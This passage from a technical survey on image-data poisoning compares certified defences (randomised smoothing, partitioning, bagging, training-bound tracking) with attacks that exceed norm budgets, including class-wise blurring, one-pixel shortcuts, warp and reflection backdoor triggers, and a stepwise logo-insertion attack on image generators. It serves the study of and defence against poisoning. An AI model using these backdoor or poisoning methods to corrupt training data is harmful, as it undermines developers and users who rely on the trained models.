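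Wang, Ni and colleagues instead train their noise with a penalty for changing the image's texture, which they measure by the correlations between channels in a network's early layers. With the first layers of an ImageNet-trained network frozen, this noise left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 33.0%, compared with 46.9% for the best of seven older methods. When they pretrained the network in a way that strengthens its early layers, accuracy rose to 47.2%.

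They call these perturbations "semantic" because of how the noise affects the network's internal channels. The word doesn't mean that the picture shows something different, such as a new background or an added object, and every colour value stays within 8/255 of the original. BAIT keeps to the same limit, so both responses to pretraining improve the search within the same norm ball without changing the threat model.

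Small perturbations may have even less effect on larger pretrained models. Cai and colleagues tested six kinds of noise by fine-tuning only the final layers of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning on clean images gave 90.5% accuracy. The five older methods reduced this by less than one point, and their own method reduced it by 4.3 points, to 86.2%. CLIP scored 79.2% without fine-tuning, so training on even the most damaging "unlearnable" images improved its accuracy by seven points.

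## What do proofs of robustness to norm-bounded poisoning guarantee?

Researchers tested the defences in the previous section against particular attacks, and several became less effective when the attacker planned for them. A certificate covers every poisoned dataset within a stated threat model, so it also holds against new attacks within that model. Unlike the theorem behind adversarial training, most certificates protect one prediction at a time, so they can cover a single target such as the otter.

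A proof about every possible poisoned dataset needs an exact rule for which datasets the attacker may produce. "Any change that a labeller would overlook" may be closer to what an attacker wants, but nobody can calculate with it. The best argument for norm budgets is that a norm ball is exact and its geometry is simple enough that mathematicians can often work out the worst case inside it.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

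Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, adapted randomised smoothing, an evasion defence that adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. RAB adds the noise to the training data:

1. The defender makes many copies of the training set and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in every image.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each copy.
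3. The models vote on each test image.

If the noise is large compared with the poisons, a noisy copy of the poisoned dataset is statistically hard to tell from a noisy copy of the clean one. No training algorithm can then behave very differently on the two. To make this exact, treat the whole dataset as one long list of numbers and let R be the ℓ2 size of all the attacker's changes together:

R = √(Σ ‖δᵢ‖²).

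Suppose a class wins a share p of the votes on the poisoned data. On the clean data, its share would lie between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ), where Φ(z) is again the share of a normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the winner has a share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the winner stays ahead even in the worst case as long as

R < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This bound holds for any training algorithm, and the defender can calculate it from the data they have, poisoned or not. Weber and colleagues also prove that no one can derive a tighter bound from the vote shares alone.

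In their experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of MNIST (only 60 images) or CIFAR-10 (only 50), training 1,000 models for each dataset. They also trained 200 models on 1% of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers had an ℓ2 size of 0.1, enough to change one grey pixel by about 25 steps out of 255. The ranges below cover three kinds of trigger: one pixel, four pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image.

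| RAB, accuracy (%) | Clean images | Triggered images, in tests | Triggered images, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93 | 40–41 | 23–24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57 | 43 | 24–25 |
| ImageNette | 92 | 30–39 | 9–16 |

The last two columns count only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracies from papers that count every test image. The certificate is also conservative, since on CIFAR-10 RAB classified 43% of these images correctly but could prove its answer for only about 24%.

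RAB proves only that the attacker's changes to the training pixels made no difference to the prediction. It compares the poisoned dataset with one that has the original pixels but keeps any labels the attacker changed, so false labels may still have done harm. The test image, including the trigger, is the same in both cases. If the trigger covers part of a road sign, a model trained on clean pixels might misread the sign too, and the certificate would still be correct. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead adds random noise to the labels and the test image as well as the training images.

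### How small changes add up

RAB's limit applies to the whole dataset, whereas the norm budgets in attack papers apply to each image. An attacker who changes each of m images by ε in ℓ2 norm changes the dataset by R = ε√m.

The usual benchmark lets an attacker alter 500 CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255. The largest such change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, as the first section worked out, so the joint size can reach

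1.74 × √500 ≈ 39.

RAB can't come close to that. It estimates vote shares from 1,000 models, so even a unanimous vote shows only that the true share is at least 99.3%, at the paper's confidence level. This limits the R that RAB can certify to about 2.46σ, or 0.49 for CIFAR-10, where Weber and colleagues set σ to 0.2. An R of 0.49 doesn't cover even one full-strength 8/255 poison, and it covers at most 24 poisons of size 0.1.

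To cover all 500 poisons, the defender would need a σ of about 16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Training a million models instead of 1,000 would only lower this to about 9. Rose and Oprea draw the same conclusion from the formula, remarking that noise this large would destroy the model's performance.

Two papers can both assume "an ℓ2 budget" and mean very different attackers. Under RAB's limit, the attacker may use all of R on one image or spread it over the whole training set. RAB could not give a guarantee if the threat model limited the change to each image but not the number of images changed.

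### Counting poisons and ignoring their size

Other certificates cover any attack that poisons no more than a set number of examples. Those examples can contain anything, including a visible patch or a different picture.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2020 method, assigns each training example to one of N groups by a fixed rule, such as a hash (a number computed from the example). The defender trains one model on each group, and the models vote. Poisoning can affect only the models whose groups gain or lose an example. Inserting an example changes one group, and replacing one can change two, because the new example may land in a different group from the old one.

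Suppose 3,000 models vote, and the winner gets 2,000 votes and the runner-up 500. Each corrupted model can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore survives any attack that changes up to 749 groups, which allows for 749 inserted images or 374 replaced ones. This guarantee might cover the 500 benchmark poisons, which RAB's could not, if the attacker inserted them rather than replacing existing images.

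The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images into 3,000 groups leaves 20 for each model. That may be enough to classify handwritten digits, but it would be too few to classify dog breeds well.

Bagging trains each model on k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed. If m of the n training examples are poisons, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

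q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

The defender pessimistically assumes that a single poison in a bag gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it. If q is the probability that a bag contains a poison, the prediction is safe when the winning class leads by more than 2q in vote share. With 1% poison and bags of 30, q is 0.26, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 52 percentage points. With bags of 100, q is 0.63, and no lead is large enough. With bags of 1,000 drawn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, bagging can never certify a prediction against more than 34 poisons.

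### Combining a limit on number with a limit on size

It seems too pessimistic to assume that one faintly altered image can control a whole model. Rose and Oprea's framework, from October 2026, draws random bags and adds noise to the images in them, so it can use both limits. It can also add noise to the labels and the test image, which lets it handle all four limits listed in the first section.

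Rose and Oprea calculate the guarantee with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Proving the best possible bound directly would be very hard because there are nᵏ possible bags, so they group the bags by the number of poisons, s, that each contains. They bound the divergence for each group and then average these bounds, weighting each by its group's probability.

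For Gaussian noise and poisons of ℓ2 size ε, the vote shares among models whose bags contain s poisons can shift by at most

2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1.

The formula uses total variation, the simplest f-divergence. The full method combines many divergences to get a tighter result. The table applies the formula to one poison in a bag, with σ = 0.5, the value Rose and Oprea use on MNIST.

| Size of the poison (ℓ2) | If spread evenly over an MNIST image | Largest shift in vote share |
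|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6/255 per pixel | 38 points |
| 1 | 9.1/255 per pixel | 68 points |
| 2 | 18/255 per pixel | 95 points |
| No limit | – | 100 points |

This fits what they found. Limiting each poison to a size of 1 let them certify predictions against substantially more poisons on MNIST than bagging alone could. At a size of 2, the certificate was almost the same as with no size limit.

On CIFAR-10, where σ was 0.35 in the same experiments, a full-strength 8/255 poison has a size of 1.74 and could shift the vote by almost 99 points. Assuming that the attacker stays within 8/255 therefore helps the defender hardly more than assuming that the poisons can be arbitrary images. More noise would help if the networks could still learn from the images. In their main CIFAR-10 comparisons, Rose and Oprea allow a size of only 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value when spread evenly.

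The framework's advantage over RAB is clearest on MNIST-17, the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. With 2% of the 13,007 training images poisoned, each by a size of up to 1, the poisons can have a joint size of about 16. But a bag of 100 images contains on average only two of them, with a joint size of about 1.4. The framework certified over 45% of predictions even when the attacker could also change the test image by a size of up to 1. RAB gave no useful certificates once the poison fraction passed 0.5%.

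Plain bagging was more accurate than bagging with added noise in every comparison on unpoisoned data. Noise helps when poisons are common enough to appear in many bags and small enough to be masked by noise that leaves the image recognizable. A larger ε requires a larger σ, and past some point the networks can't classify the noisy images. The defender then does better to add no noise and rely on small bags.

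Noise on labels is harder to justify, because an example has only one label, whereas a picture can lose some detail in every pixel and still be recognisable. When attackers could change both features and labels, Rose and Oprea's method beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes. On one of these, MNIST-17, it could still certify some predictions with 3.5% of the data poisoned. It did no better than bagging on full MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

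The best kind of noise depends on the norm too. In the MNIST tests without label changes or triggers, Gaussian noise was generally best for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, while uniform noise was competitive only for an ℓ1 limit with less than about 1.2% of the data poisoned. BagFlip, an earlier method that combines bagging with random replacement of pixel values, works with ℓ0 limits. An ℓ∞ limit doesn't improve its guarantee, because an attacker who can change each pixel by only one step can still change every pixel.

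All these voting methods need a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. The certificates from these methods also apply only to the voting ensemble, so a company that deploys a single ordinary network can't use them.

### Following every parameter through training

Sosnin and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on gradient-based training, analyse a single model without changing how the developer trains it. For each parameter, their program keeps a lowest and a highest value that the attacker could have brought about. Both start at the parameter's initial value. For each batch of training data, the program then does the following:

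1. It bounds each example's gradient, allowing for any parameters within the current ranges.
2. It works out how much further the gradient could move if the attacker poisoned that example within the limits on features and labels.
3. For each parameter, it picks the n examples whose poisoning could move that parameter furthest.
4. It widens the ranges to include every possible update.

At the end, the program checks whether a test image gets the same class for all parameters within the final ranges. If it does, no allowed attack could have changed the prediction. The method also covers an attacker who adds or removes whole examples, as long as training clips each example's gradient to a maximum size.

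The proof is valid, but the ranges can grow far beyond what an attacker could achieve. Suppose ten points all have x = 1 and y = 1, and a program fits y = bx by starting at b = 0 and repeatedly moving b halfway towards the average y. An attacker can shift one label by up to 1, so the average lies between 0.9 and 1.1. To find the lowest possible new b, the program adds the smallest upward step to the lowest old b. But the smallest step happens when the old b is at its highest, so the calculation assumes that the old b is at its lowest and its highest at the same time.

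| Steps of training | What the attacker can really achieve | Range the program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −4.7 to 6.7 |

With many parameters, the program further exaggerates what the attacker can do, because it may let the attacker poison different examples to move each parameter. Useful guarantees therefore tend to require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The limit n applies to each batch, so a certificate for n = 5 covers an attacker who can poison five examples in every batch. It also covers the much weaker attacker who can poison only five in total.

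Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to household electricity data, retinal scans and a network that steers a car. To classify the retinal scans as normal or abnormal, they used a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer of 100 units. They first trained it without the rarest disease, then added scans of that disease, which the attacker might have poisoned, and retrained only the dense layer. Once the attacker could alter about 500 of the 6,000 scans in each batch by 0.02 (around 5/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1), the guaranteed accuracy fell below what the network had achieved before fine-tuning, so the developer could no longer prove that the new data had helped.

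Robustness to backdoors was even harder to guarantee. A change of only 0.009 to the test inputs reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50% even without any poisoning, so the weakness came from how the network responded to altered inputs.

They also compared their method with partitioning on MNIST, with an attacker who could only flip labels. Partitioning used 3,000 models and did at least as well in every setting. But tracking the parameters usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and it produces one normal model.

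### Exact answers for very small problems

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this exaggeration by writing the whole of training as one mathematical problem, a mixed-integer program. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker has changed it. Other variables and equations describe every prediction, gradient and parameter update, and the errors on the test data. A general-purpose solver searches for the most damaging attack and calculates an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. If the damage from the worst attack it finds equals that bound, the developer has both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate.

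A method like this is sound (it never gives a false guarantee) and complete (it finds every true guarantee). The parameter-tracking method is sound but not complete. The difference can be large. On the small datasets in the 2026 paper, the older incomplete methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

Those datasets are very small: 80 measurements of iris flowers, records of 320 diabetes patients, and 100 artificial points in two dimensions. The model was always a single linear layer. On the artificial points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five or fewer labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. If the solver runs out of time, its upper bound on the damage is still valid but may be too high.

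The equations allow for an ℓ∞ limit on features, but the experiments involve only changed labels or entirely replaced points, so they don't show how quickly the solver would handle small changes to images. The guarantee also applies to one random starting point and one order of the training data, so a developer who restarts training with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

### What "provably unlearnable" data proves

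A photographer who adds protective noise to pictures wants a different guarantee, that no model trained on them can become accurate. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) offers a certificate with this aim. The paper still limits the noise in each image with a norm budget, but the ball in its theorem surrounds a model's parameters.

The owner trains a stand-in model on the protected images and then makes 1,000 variants by adding Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to all its parameters. The owner tests each variant on clean images. Now suppose someone else's model is a random draw from the same kind of Gaussian distribution, but centred up to a distance η from the stand-in. The theorem states that, with probability at least 90%, its accuracy is no higher than that of the stand-in's variants at the percentile

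Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + η/σ).

With η = 1 and σ = 0.8, that is about the 99.4th percentile, so the owner looks at roughly the sixth-best variant, or a slightly better one to allow for sampling error.

For the authors' own noise, the certified ceilings were 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.6% on 100 classes of ImageNet, all close to random guessing. (These figures include an adjustment for differences in accuracy between the stand-in models.)

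The theorem covers random draws of parameters, whereas a scraper chooses parameters by training, so the guarantee is much weaker than the word "provably" suggests. In a network with 11 million parameters, random noise almost never points in the particular direction that would improve the model, but fine-tuning searches for it. Wang and colleagues showed this themselves with a stand-in trained on Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, which had a certified ceiling of 9.0% for η = 1. By fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, they raised its accuracy from below 15% to nearly 60% while moving its parameters a distance of no more than 2. With their own noise, accuracy rose only from 10.7% to 13.0% in the same kind of test, which is encouraging but comes from an experiment and not from the theorem.

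It is also unclear whether the theorem covers an ordinary scraper's model. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on their protected data and found that individual parameters typically differed by about 0.01 between runs. They argue that the certificate should apply because the random variants span a much wider range. But a difference of 0.01 in each of 11 million parameters puts two networks about 33 apart. That is far beyond η = 1, so the trained networks are too far away to be in the small ball. They are also much too close to be typical random variants, which lie about 830 from their centre when σ = 0.25.

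### Attacks outside the set

If a developer fails to obtain a certificate, that doesn't mean an attack exists, as the gap between RAB's tested and certified accuracy shows.

The kind of limit a certificate uses determines which attacks it leaves out. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 steps is a change with an ℓ2 size of about 4.3, nearly nine times the most that RAB could certify with its CIFAR-10 settings. Any labeller would still accept the result. Under partitioning, the same photograph counts as one replaced image, as does a photograph with a stranger pasted into it. But someone who supplies 10% of a scraped dataset far exceeds the 3.5% poison that Rose and Oprea reached on their easiest task, even if each picture is changed by only one step.

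A robustness proof can't show that its own assumptions hold. A defender can prove that a prediction withstands 300 poisoned examples, but the proof doesn't show whether the dataset contains 30 or 3,000. To judge that, the defender needs to know where the data came from and who was able to change it.

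## Which image poisons fall outside norm budgets?

If a 32 × 32 pixel picture has a black left half and a white right half, moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white. Each of the column's 96 colour values changes by the full range, from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, compared with 1.74 for the largest change that the 8/255 limit allows. But the new picture still looks half black and half white, and few people would notice the difference without seeing the two side by side.

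The change is large because the edge is sharp. If the picture instead faded evenly from black to white across its 32 columns, neighbouring columns would differ by about 8.2 steps, so the same shift would have an ℓ∞ size of about 8.2/255, just over the limit.

Raising the ℓ∞ budget ε doesn't solve the problem of shifted images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would allow any shift, and it would also let the attacker replace the image with any other. But developers treat shifted copies of an image as interchangeable, since ordinary random cropping shifts images and keeps their labels.

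Shifting every cat in the training set by one pixel would make a weak poison, though, because random cropping would hide the pattern. A poison has to give the network something to learn, and attackers have found several ways to do that without staying in a small norm ball.

### The same objection to test-time attacks

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already made this point about evasion attacks in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They noted that shifting a whole image by one pixel is subtle to people but large in any of these norms. In well over fifty papers on defences, they found the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, but didn't find a compelling example.

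Real attackers seem to have easier options than keeping their changes to an image within a norm budget. People who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers make their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

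Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit:

- **Indistinguishable change:** nobody can tell the altered input from its original.
- **Content-preserving change:** the change may be obvious, but the input still shows the same thing, such as the same person.
- **Non-suspicious input:** anything goes if it looks like a real input, and there need not be an original.
- **Content-constrained input:** anything goes if it has the required content, such as a cat of some kind, or malware that still runs.
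- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes.

Their paper mentions poisoning only in passing, but most of this scheme applies to it. People who protect their own photographs need a content-preserving change. Someone who wants to get a poison labelled "dog" past a reviewer needs a believable picture, but it can be of any dog. A small norm ball fits neither case well, because it describes an indistinguishable change.

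Such a change is hard to justify for poisoning too. Software that compares a file with its original would catch a change of a single step, and a defender without the original can only judge whether the picture looks suspicious. The poisoner also has more freedom over the starting image than the evasion attacker in those fifty papers. Geiping and colleagues' attacker could choose which Labrador photographs to alter, and a real attacker could also take new ones.

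However, the timing is different and helps the defender. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker must move first, as a poisoner normally does because the images arrive before training. The developer can then examine the images as a group, and many poisons rely on a pattern that recurs across the group.

### Blurring each class differently

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, make data unlearnable by blurring each class differently. For each class in CIFAR-10, the data owner generates a 3 × 3 grid of weights. One weight, in a random position, is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The owner then slides the grid over every picture in the class, replacing each colour value with the weighted sum of the nine values under the grid, and divides the whole picture by its largest value to bring the values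 back between 0 and 1. This takes about 11 seconds for the whole dataset, compared with 24 minutes for error-minimising noise, and needs no neural network.

The black-and-white picture shows why these changes are so large. The eight small weights average 0.15, so all nine weights add up to about 2.2. If the weight of 1 is in the middle, a black pixel next to the white half has three small weights falling on white pixels, so its new value is 0.45 / 2.2 ≈ 0.20. This is a change of about 52 steps, more than six times the 8/255 limit. In eight cases out of nine, the weight of 1 is not in the middle, and the filter also moves the picture partly to one side. Some of the measured distance probably comes from this kind of shift, which people hardly notice.

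A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 18.48% accuracy on clean ones, down from 94.66%. A network still reached 90.47% when all ten classes shared a single filter, so the blur itself destroys little of the content. The damage comes from the link between blur and label. The poisoned network classified 99.91% of test images correctly when each was blurred with its own class's filter, but only 2.53% when each was blurred with the next class's filter.

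Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, measured the average change to a CIFAR-10 image in seven unlearnable datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 6.63 | 0.54 |
| Regions-4 (grid-like noise) | 1.72 | 0.03 |
| Error-minimising noise | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 1.45 | 0.03 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 1.32 | 0.03 |
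| One-pixel shortcut | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.99 | 0.09 |

CUDA's changes are at least 3.8 times as large in ℓ2 as those in any other dataset. The one-pixel attack is harder to categorize because it has the largest ℓ∞ size in the table but a smaller ℓ2 size than the noise that stays within 8/255.

Adversarial training, which undoes most norm-bounded noise, helps much less against CUDA, because no usable training ball contains changes this large.

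| Training on CIFAR-10 with CUDA | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.48% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 44.40% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 32.85% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 16/255 | 19.32% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 51.19% |

With a radius of 4/255, the same training reached 88.62% accuracy on error-minimising noise, almost as high as on clean data. Against CUDA, raising the ℓ∞ radius lowered accuracy. Even 16/255 is much smaller than the largest changes made by CUDA's blur, and a larger radius also makes the network ignore more legitimate detail.

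Like norm-bounded noise, CUDA fails when much of the data stays clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 blurred, the network reached 85.61% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. At every share tested, adding the blurred images changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either direction, though Sadasivan and colleagues present these partial-protection results as a success.

### Learning from blurred data anyway

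Sadasivan and colleagues tried to break their own method. Blurring the images again at random left accuracy at 13.37% or below, which is lower than with no defense. They also trained a network against filters meant to reverse the blur, and its accuracy reached at most 46.21%.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura instead sharpened each image with a slightly different filter, so that two images from one class no longer shared exactly the same treatment. They then removed fine detail, keeping only the lowest 30% of frequencies on CIFAR-10.

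| Accuracy on clean images (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 94.3 | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Trained on CUDA | 23.3 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| Random sharpening only | 29.0 | 27.3 | 6.3 |
| Removing fine detail only | 37.5 | 21.1 | 40.8 |
| Both | 78.5 | 53.3 | 43.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the two steps restore far more accuracy together than either does alone. On ImageNet-100, nearly all the improvement comes from the filter, and accuracy reaches only about half of its normal level, hardly better than the 40% that Sadasivan and colleagues got from adversarial training. CUDA is much weaker on small images than it first seemed, but it still does a lot of damage on larger ones. The best share of frequencies to keep also varied from 5% to 40%, and a scraper without clean test images would have trouble finding it.

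### One pixel as a shortcut

Wu and colleagues set one pixel per class to an extreme colour. To test whether networks rely on that pixel or the picture, they moved the changes from one training image to another. A network trained on the one-pixel data gave the label that belonged to the pixel 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for error-minimising noise. A network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so the pictures had lost almost none of their content.

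The attack isn't peculiar to convolutional networks. Two compact vision transformers, which work quite differently, fell to about 18% accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then combined the pixel with error-minimising noise. Adversarial training brought accuracy to 83.02% on the noise alone but only 10.61% on the combination. An owner can thus start from an ordinary norm-bounded poison and add one small change outside the ball, and the usual defence stops working. (JPEG compression, as noted earlier, does undo most of the harm from the pixel alone.)

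### Warps, reflections and real objects

Backdoor triggers allow more changes of this kind, because the attacker can also alter the test image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp. The attacker lays a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the picture and gives each one a small random displacement, apparently about half a pixel on average in each direction. The displacements are interpolated smoothly between the points, and each pixel takes its colour from the displaced position. The attacker uses the same warp on every picture.

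A warp only moves what is already in the image, but it can still exceed a norm budget. At a sharp black-and-white edge, a shift of half a pixel mixes the two colours equally, which changes a pixel's value by about 127 out of 255, or about 16 times the 8/255 limit.

Nguyen and Tran warped 10% of the training images and relabelled them as the target class. At first the networks learned faint pixel-level traces of the warping, which an existing backdoor detector could find. The researchers therefore applied random variations of the warp to another 20% of the images and left their labels correct, so that the network had to respond to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and put 99.55% of warped images in the target class.

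They avoided plain shifts, rotations and changes of perspective because a camera at a different angle produces those too, so an innocent photograph could set off the backdoor. In general, the more ordinary a natural trigger looks, the more often it may turn up by accident.

In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) use a reflection as the trigger, like one in a photo taken through a window. They add it with a mathematical model of how real reflections form, and report high success rates on five datasets. A reflection that adds a fifth of full brightness to a dark pixel raises its value by 51 on the 0–255 scale.

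People found reflections much easier to spot than warps. Nguyen and Tran tested five kinds of trigger on human inspectors.

| Trigger | Altered images that people took for clean |
|---|---|
| Warp | 38.6% |
| Patch | 8.7% |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% |
| Reflection | 2.3% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% |

The warp fooled people far more often than the others, but the paper's title overstates this by calling it "imperceptible". People still spotted more than 60% of the warped pictures, although they also wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones.

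Nguyen and Tran's attacker controls the whole training process and hands the victim a finished model. Their experiments are good evidence that a network can learn a warp as a trigger, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can only contribute images and may not be able to change the labels.

A physical object can also be a trigger. Nguyen and Tran give the example of a face-recognition system that lets in anyone with a particular sticker on their face. An attacker could poison such a system with ordinary, unedited photographs of people wearing the sticker, so there would be no original from which to measure δ. The attacker could take a second photograph without the sticker for comparison, but if the person moved slightly between the two, the outline of the face alone might produce an ℓ∞ distance close to 1.

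The closest *WaNet* comes to a physical test is photographing warped pictures on a screen under poor conditions. The attack still worked nearly 100% of the time, so the trigger can survive a camera. But the screen was displaying a digitally altered picture, which isn't quite the same as a sticker in a real scene.

### Logos painted into training images

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company owner who wants free publicity. The owner adds the company's logo to a set of attractive pictures, an edit that image generators have made easy, and uploads them to a site where people share training data. If someone fine-tunes an image generator on the set, a request for "a backpack on a sunny hill" may then produce a backpack with the logo on it.

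The attack relies on these generators' ability to learn anything that keeps recurring in their training pictures, whether or not the captions mention it. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned one, SDXL, on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then asked for a cosy campfire scene, the toy appeared in it.

The attacker's program inserts a logo in three stages:

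1. It fine-tunes SDXL on a few pictures of the logo, typically 20 to 30 for an invented one, so that SDXL can draw it.
2. It adds a little noise to the picture and has SDXL clean it up with the instruction that a logo is "pasted on it". After a few rounds the logo emerges somewhere plausible, such as on a bag or the back of a chair. A detector records the location.
3. It returns to the original picture and repaints only that region in the picture's own style, then enlarges the region and refines the details.

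The captions are unchanged and still true. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train, because the logo is in the picture itself.

These changes are well outside the usual budget of 8/255, which allows a change of at most 8 steps per colour value. On pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, the average PSNR was 24.81 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 15 steps. If almost all of the change fell on 2% of the picture, the typical change there would be about 100 steps. The changes look smaller by LPIPS, with an average score of 0.095, less than half of what Duan and colleagues measured for their noise within 8/255.

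To test whether people would notice the poisons, the researchers asked participants to act as trainers choosing images for a dataset. Each participant saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images, one at a time, and accepted or rejected each with a reason. The instructions warned that some images had been manipulated. Participants flagged few of the poisoned images but easily caught logos pasted in at random positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that others have since overtaken, did slightly better than the participants, but it rejected poisoned images about as often as it wrongly rejected originals.

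This is a fairly demanding test, since people who download a dataset don't usually get a warning, and all 25 poisoned images carried the same logo. But the attackers made their task easier by favoring busy scenes and dropping any picture in which the logo looked wrong, as it tended to in snowfields and other plain settings.

The next table shows how often the fine-tuned generator produced the logo. For the middle column, the attacker added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures, and the user included the same phrase in the request. For the last column, the attacker put logos only in pictures of backpacks, and the user asked for a backpack.

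| Share of images with the logo | Any request | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a trigger phrase, the attack needs a very large share of the data. That is realistic when one person uploads the whole dataset, as in the researchers' scenario, but not when an attacker contributes a few pictures to a huge web scrape. The version triggered by common phrases is more worrying because it needs only 5% of the data, and people often type phrases like "high quality".

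The logo can also spread. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's output, it produced logos too.

The attack relies on repeating a logo across images, which also gives defenders a way to detect it. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the set, it often noticed the recurring logo, and after finding one it reliably found others. It still missed some when they joined four pictures into one image. They left a more efficient version of this check for future work.

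### Poisons that only have to be valid images

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) does not require poisons to look like anything in particular. A poison may be any picture that fits the file format, with whole-number colour values from 0 to 255, and carry any of the ten CIFAR-10 labels.

The attacker knows the network's current parameters and intervenes at every training step, computing a harmful gradient and then searching for images that would produce it. The search is like the gradient matching in *Witches' Brew*, except that the attacker clips the images to the valid pixel range instead of to a small norm ball around a photograph.

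Training collapsed in three out of four runs when poisons made up 1% of each batch and the victim used SGD. That 1% is a remarkably small share, since norm-bounded availability attacks usually do little unless the attacker alters nearly all of the data. The same attack slowed training with Adam, which rescales the gradients, but did not ruin the network. The network was also small and reached only about 67% accuracy without poison.

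The paper compares three sets of permitted poisons: any real numbers, any valid image, and valid images very close to a genuine one. Each tighter limit weakened the attack. However, the comparison provides little evidence about the norm budgets that other researchers use, because the third set is extremely small. The paper's definition limits the total absolute change across all 3,072 values to 32 steps of 1/255, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would allow 24,576.

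Much of the attack's strength also comes from the attacker's ability to watch the network train and supply fresh images at each step. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, since poisoners don't normally have that access.

### What counts as an unrestricted change?

Defenders of norm budgets can reasonably reply that many of these changes are easy to see, and that a norm at least sets the same rule for everyone, whereas "unrestricted" could mean almost anything.

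Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tried to make the term precise for evasion. In their definition, the attacker starts from a real image that the model classifies correctly and applies a transformation that no ℓp norm limits. The result counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. People would most often give it the same label as the original.
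2. The model gives it a different label.
3. On average, people's ratings of how modified it looks are within a tolerance Δ of their ratings for real images.

The second condition would have to change for poisoning, because the harm appears in a model that someone trains later. The other two carry over fairly well. The definition requires an original image, so it excludes images made from scratch and would also exclude photographs of people wearing a sticker.

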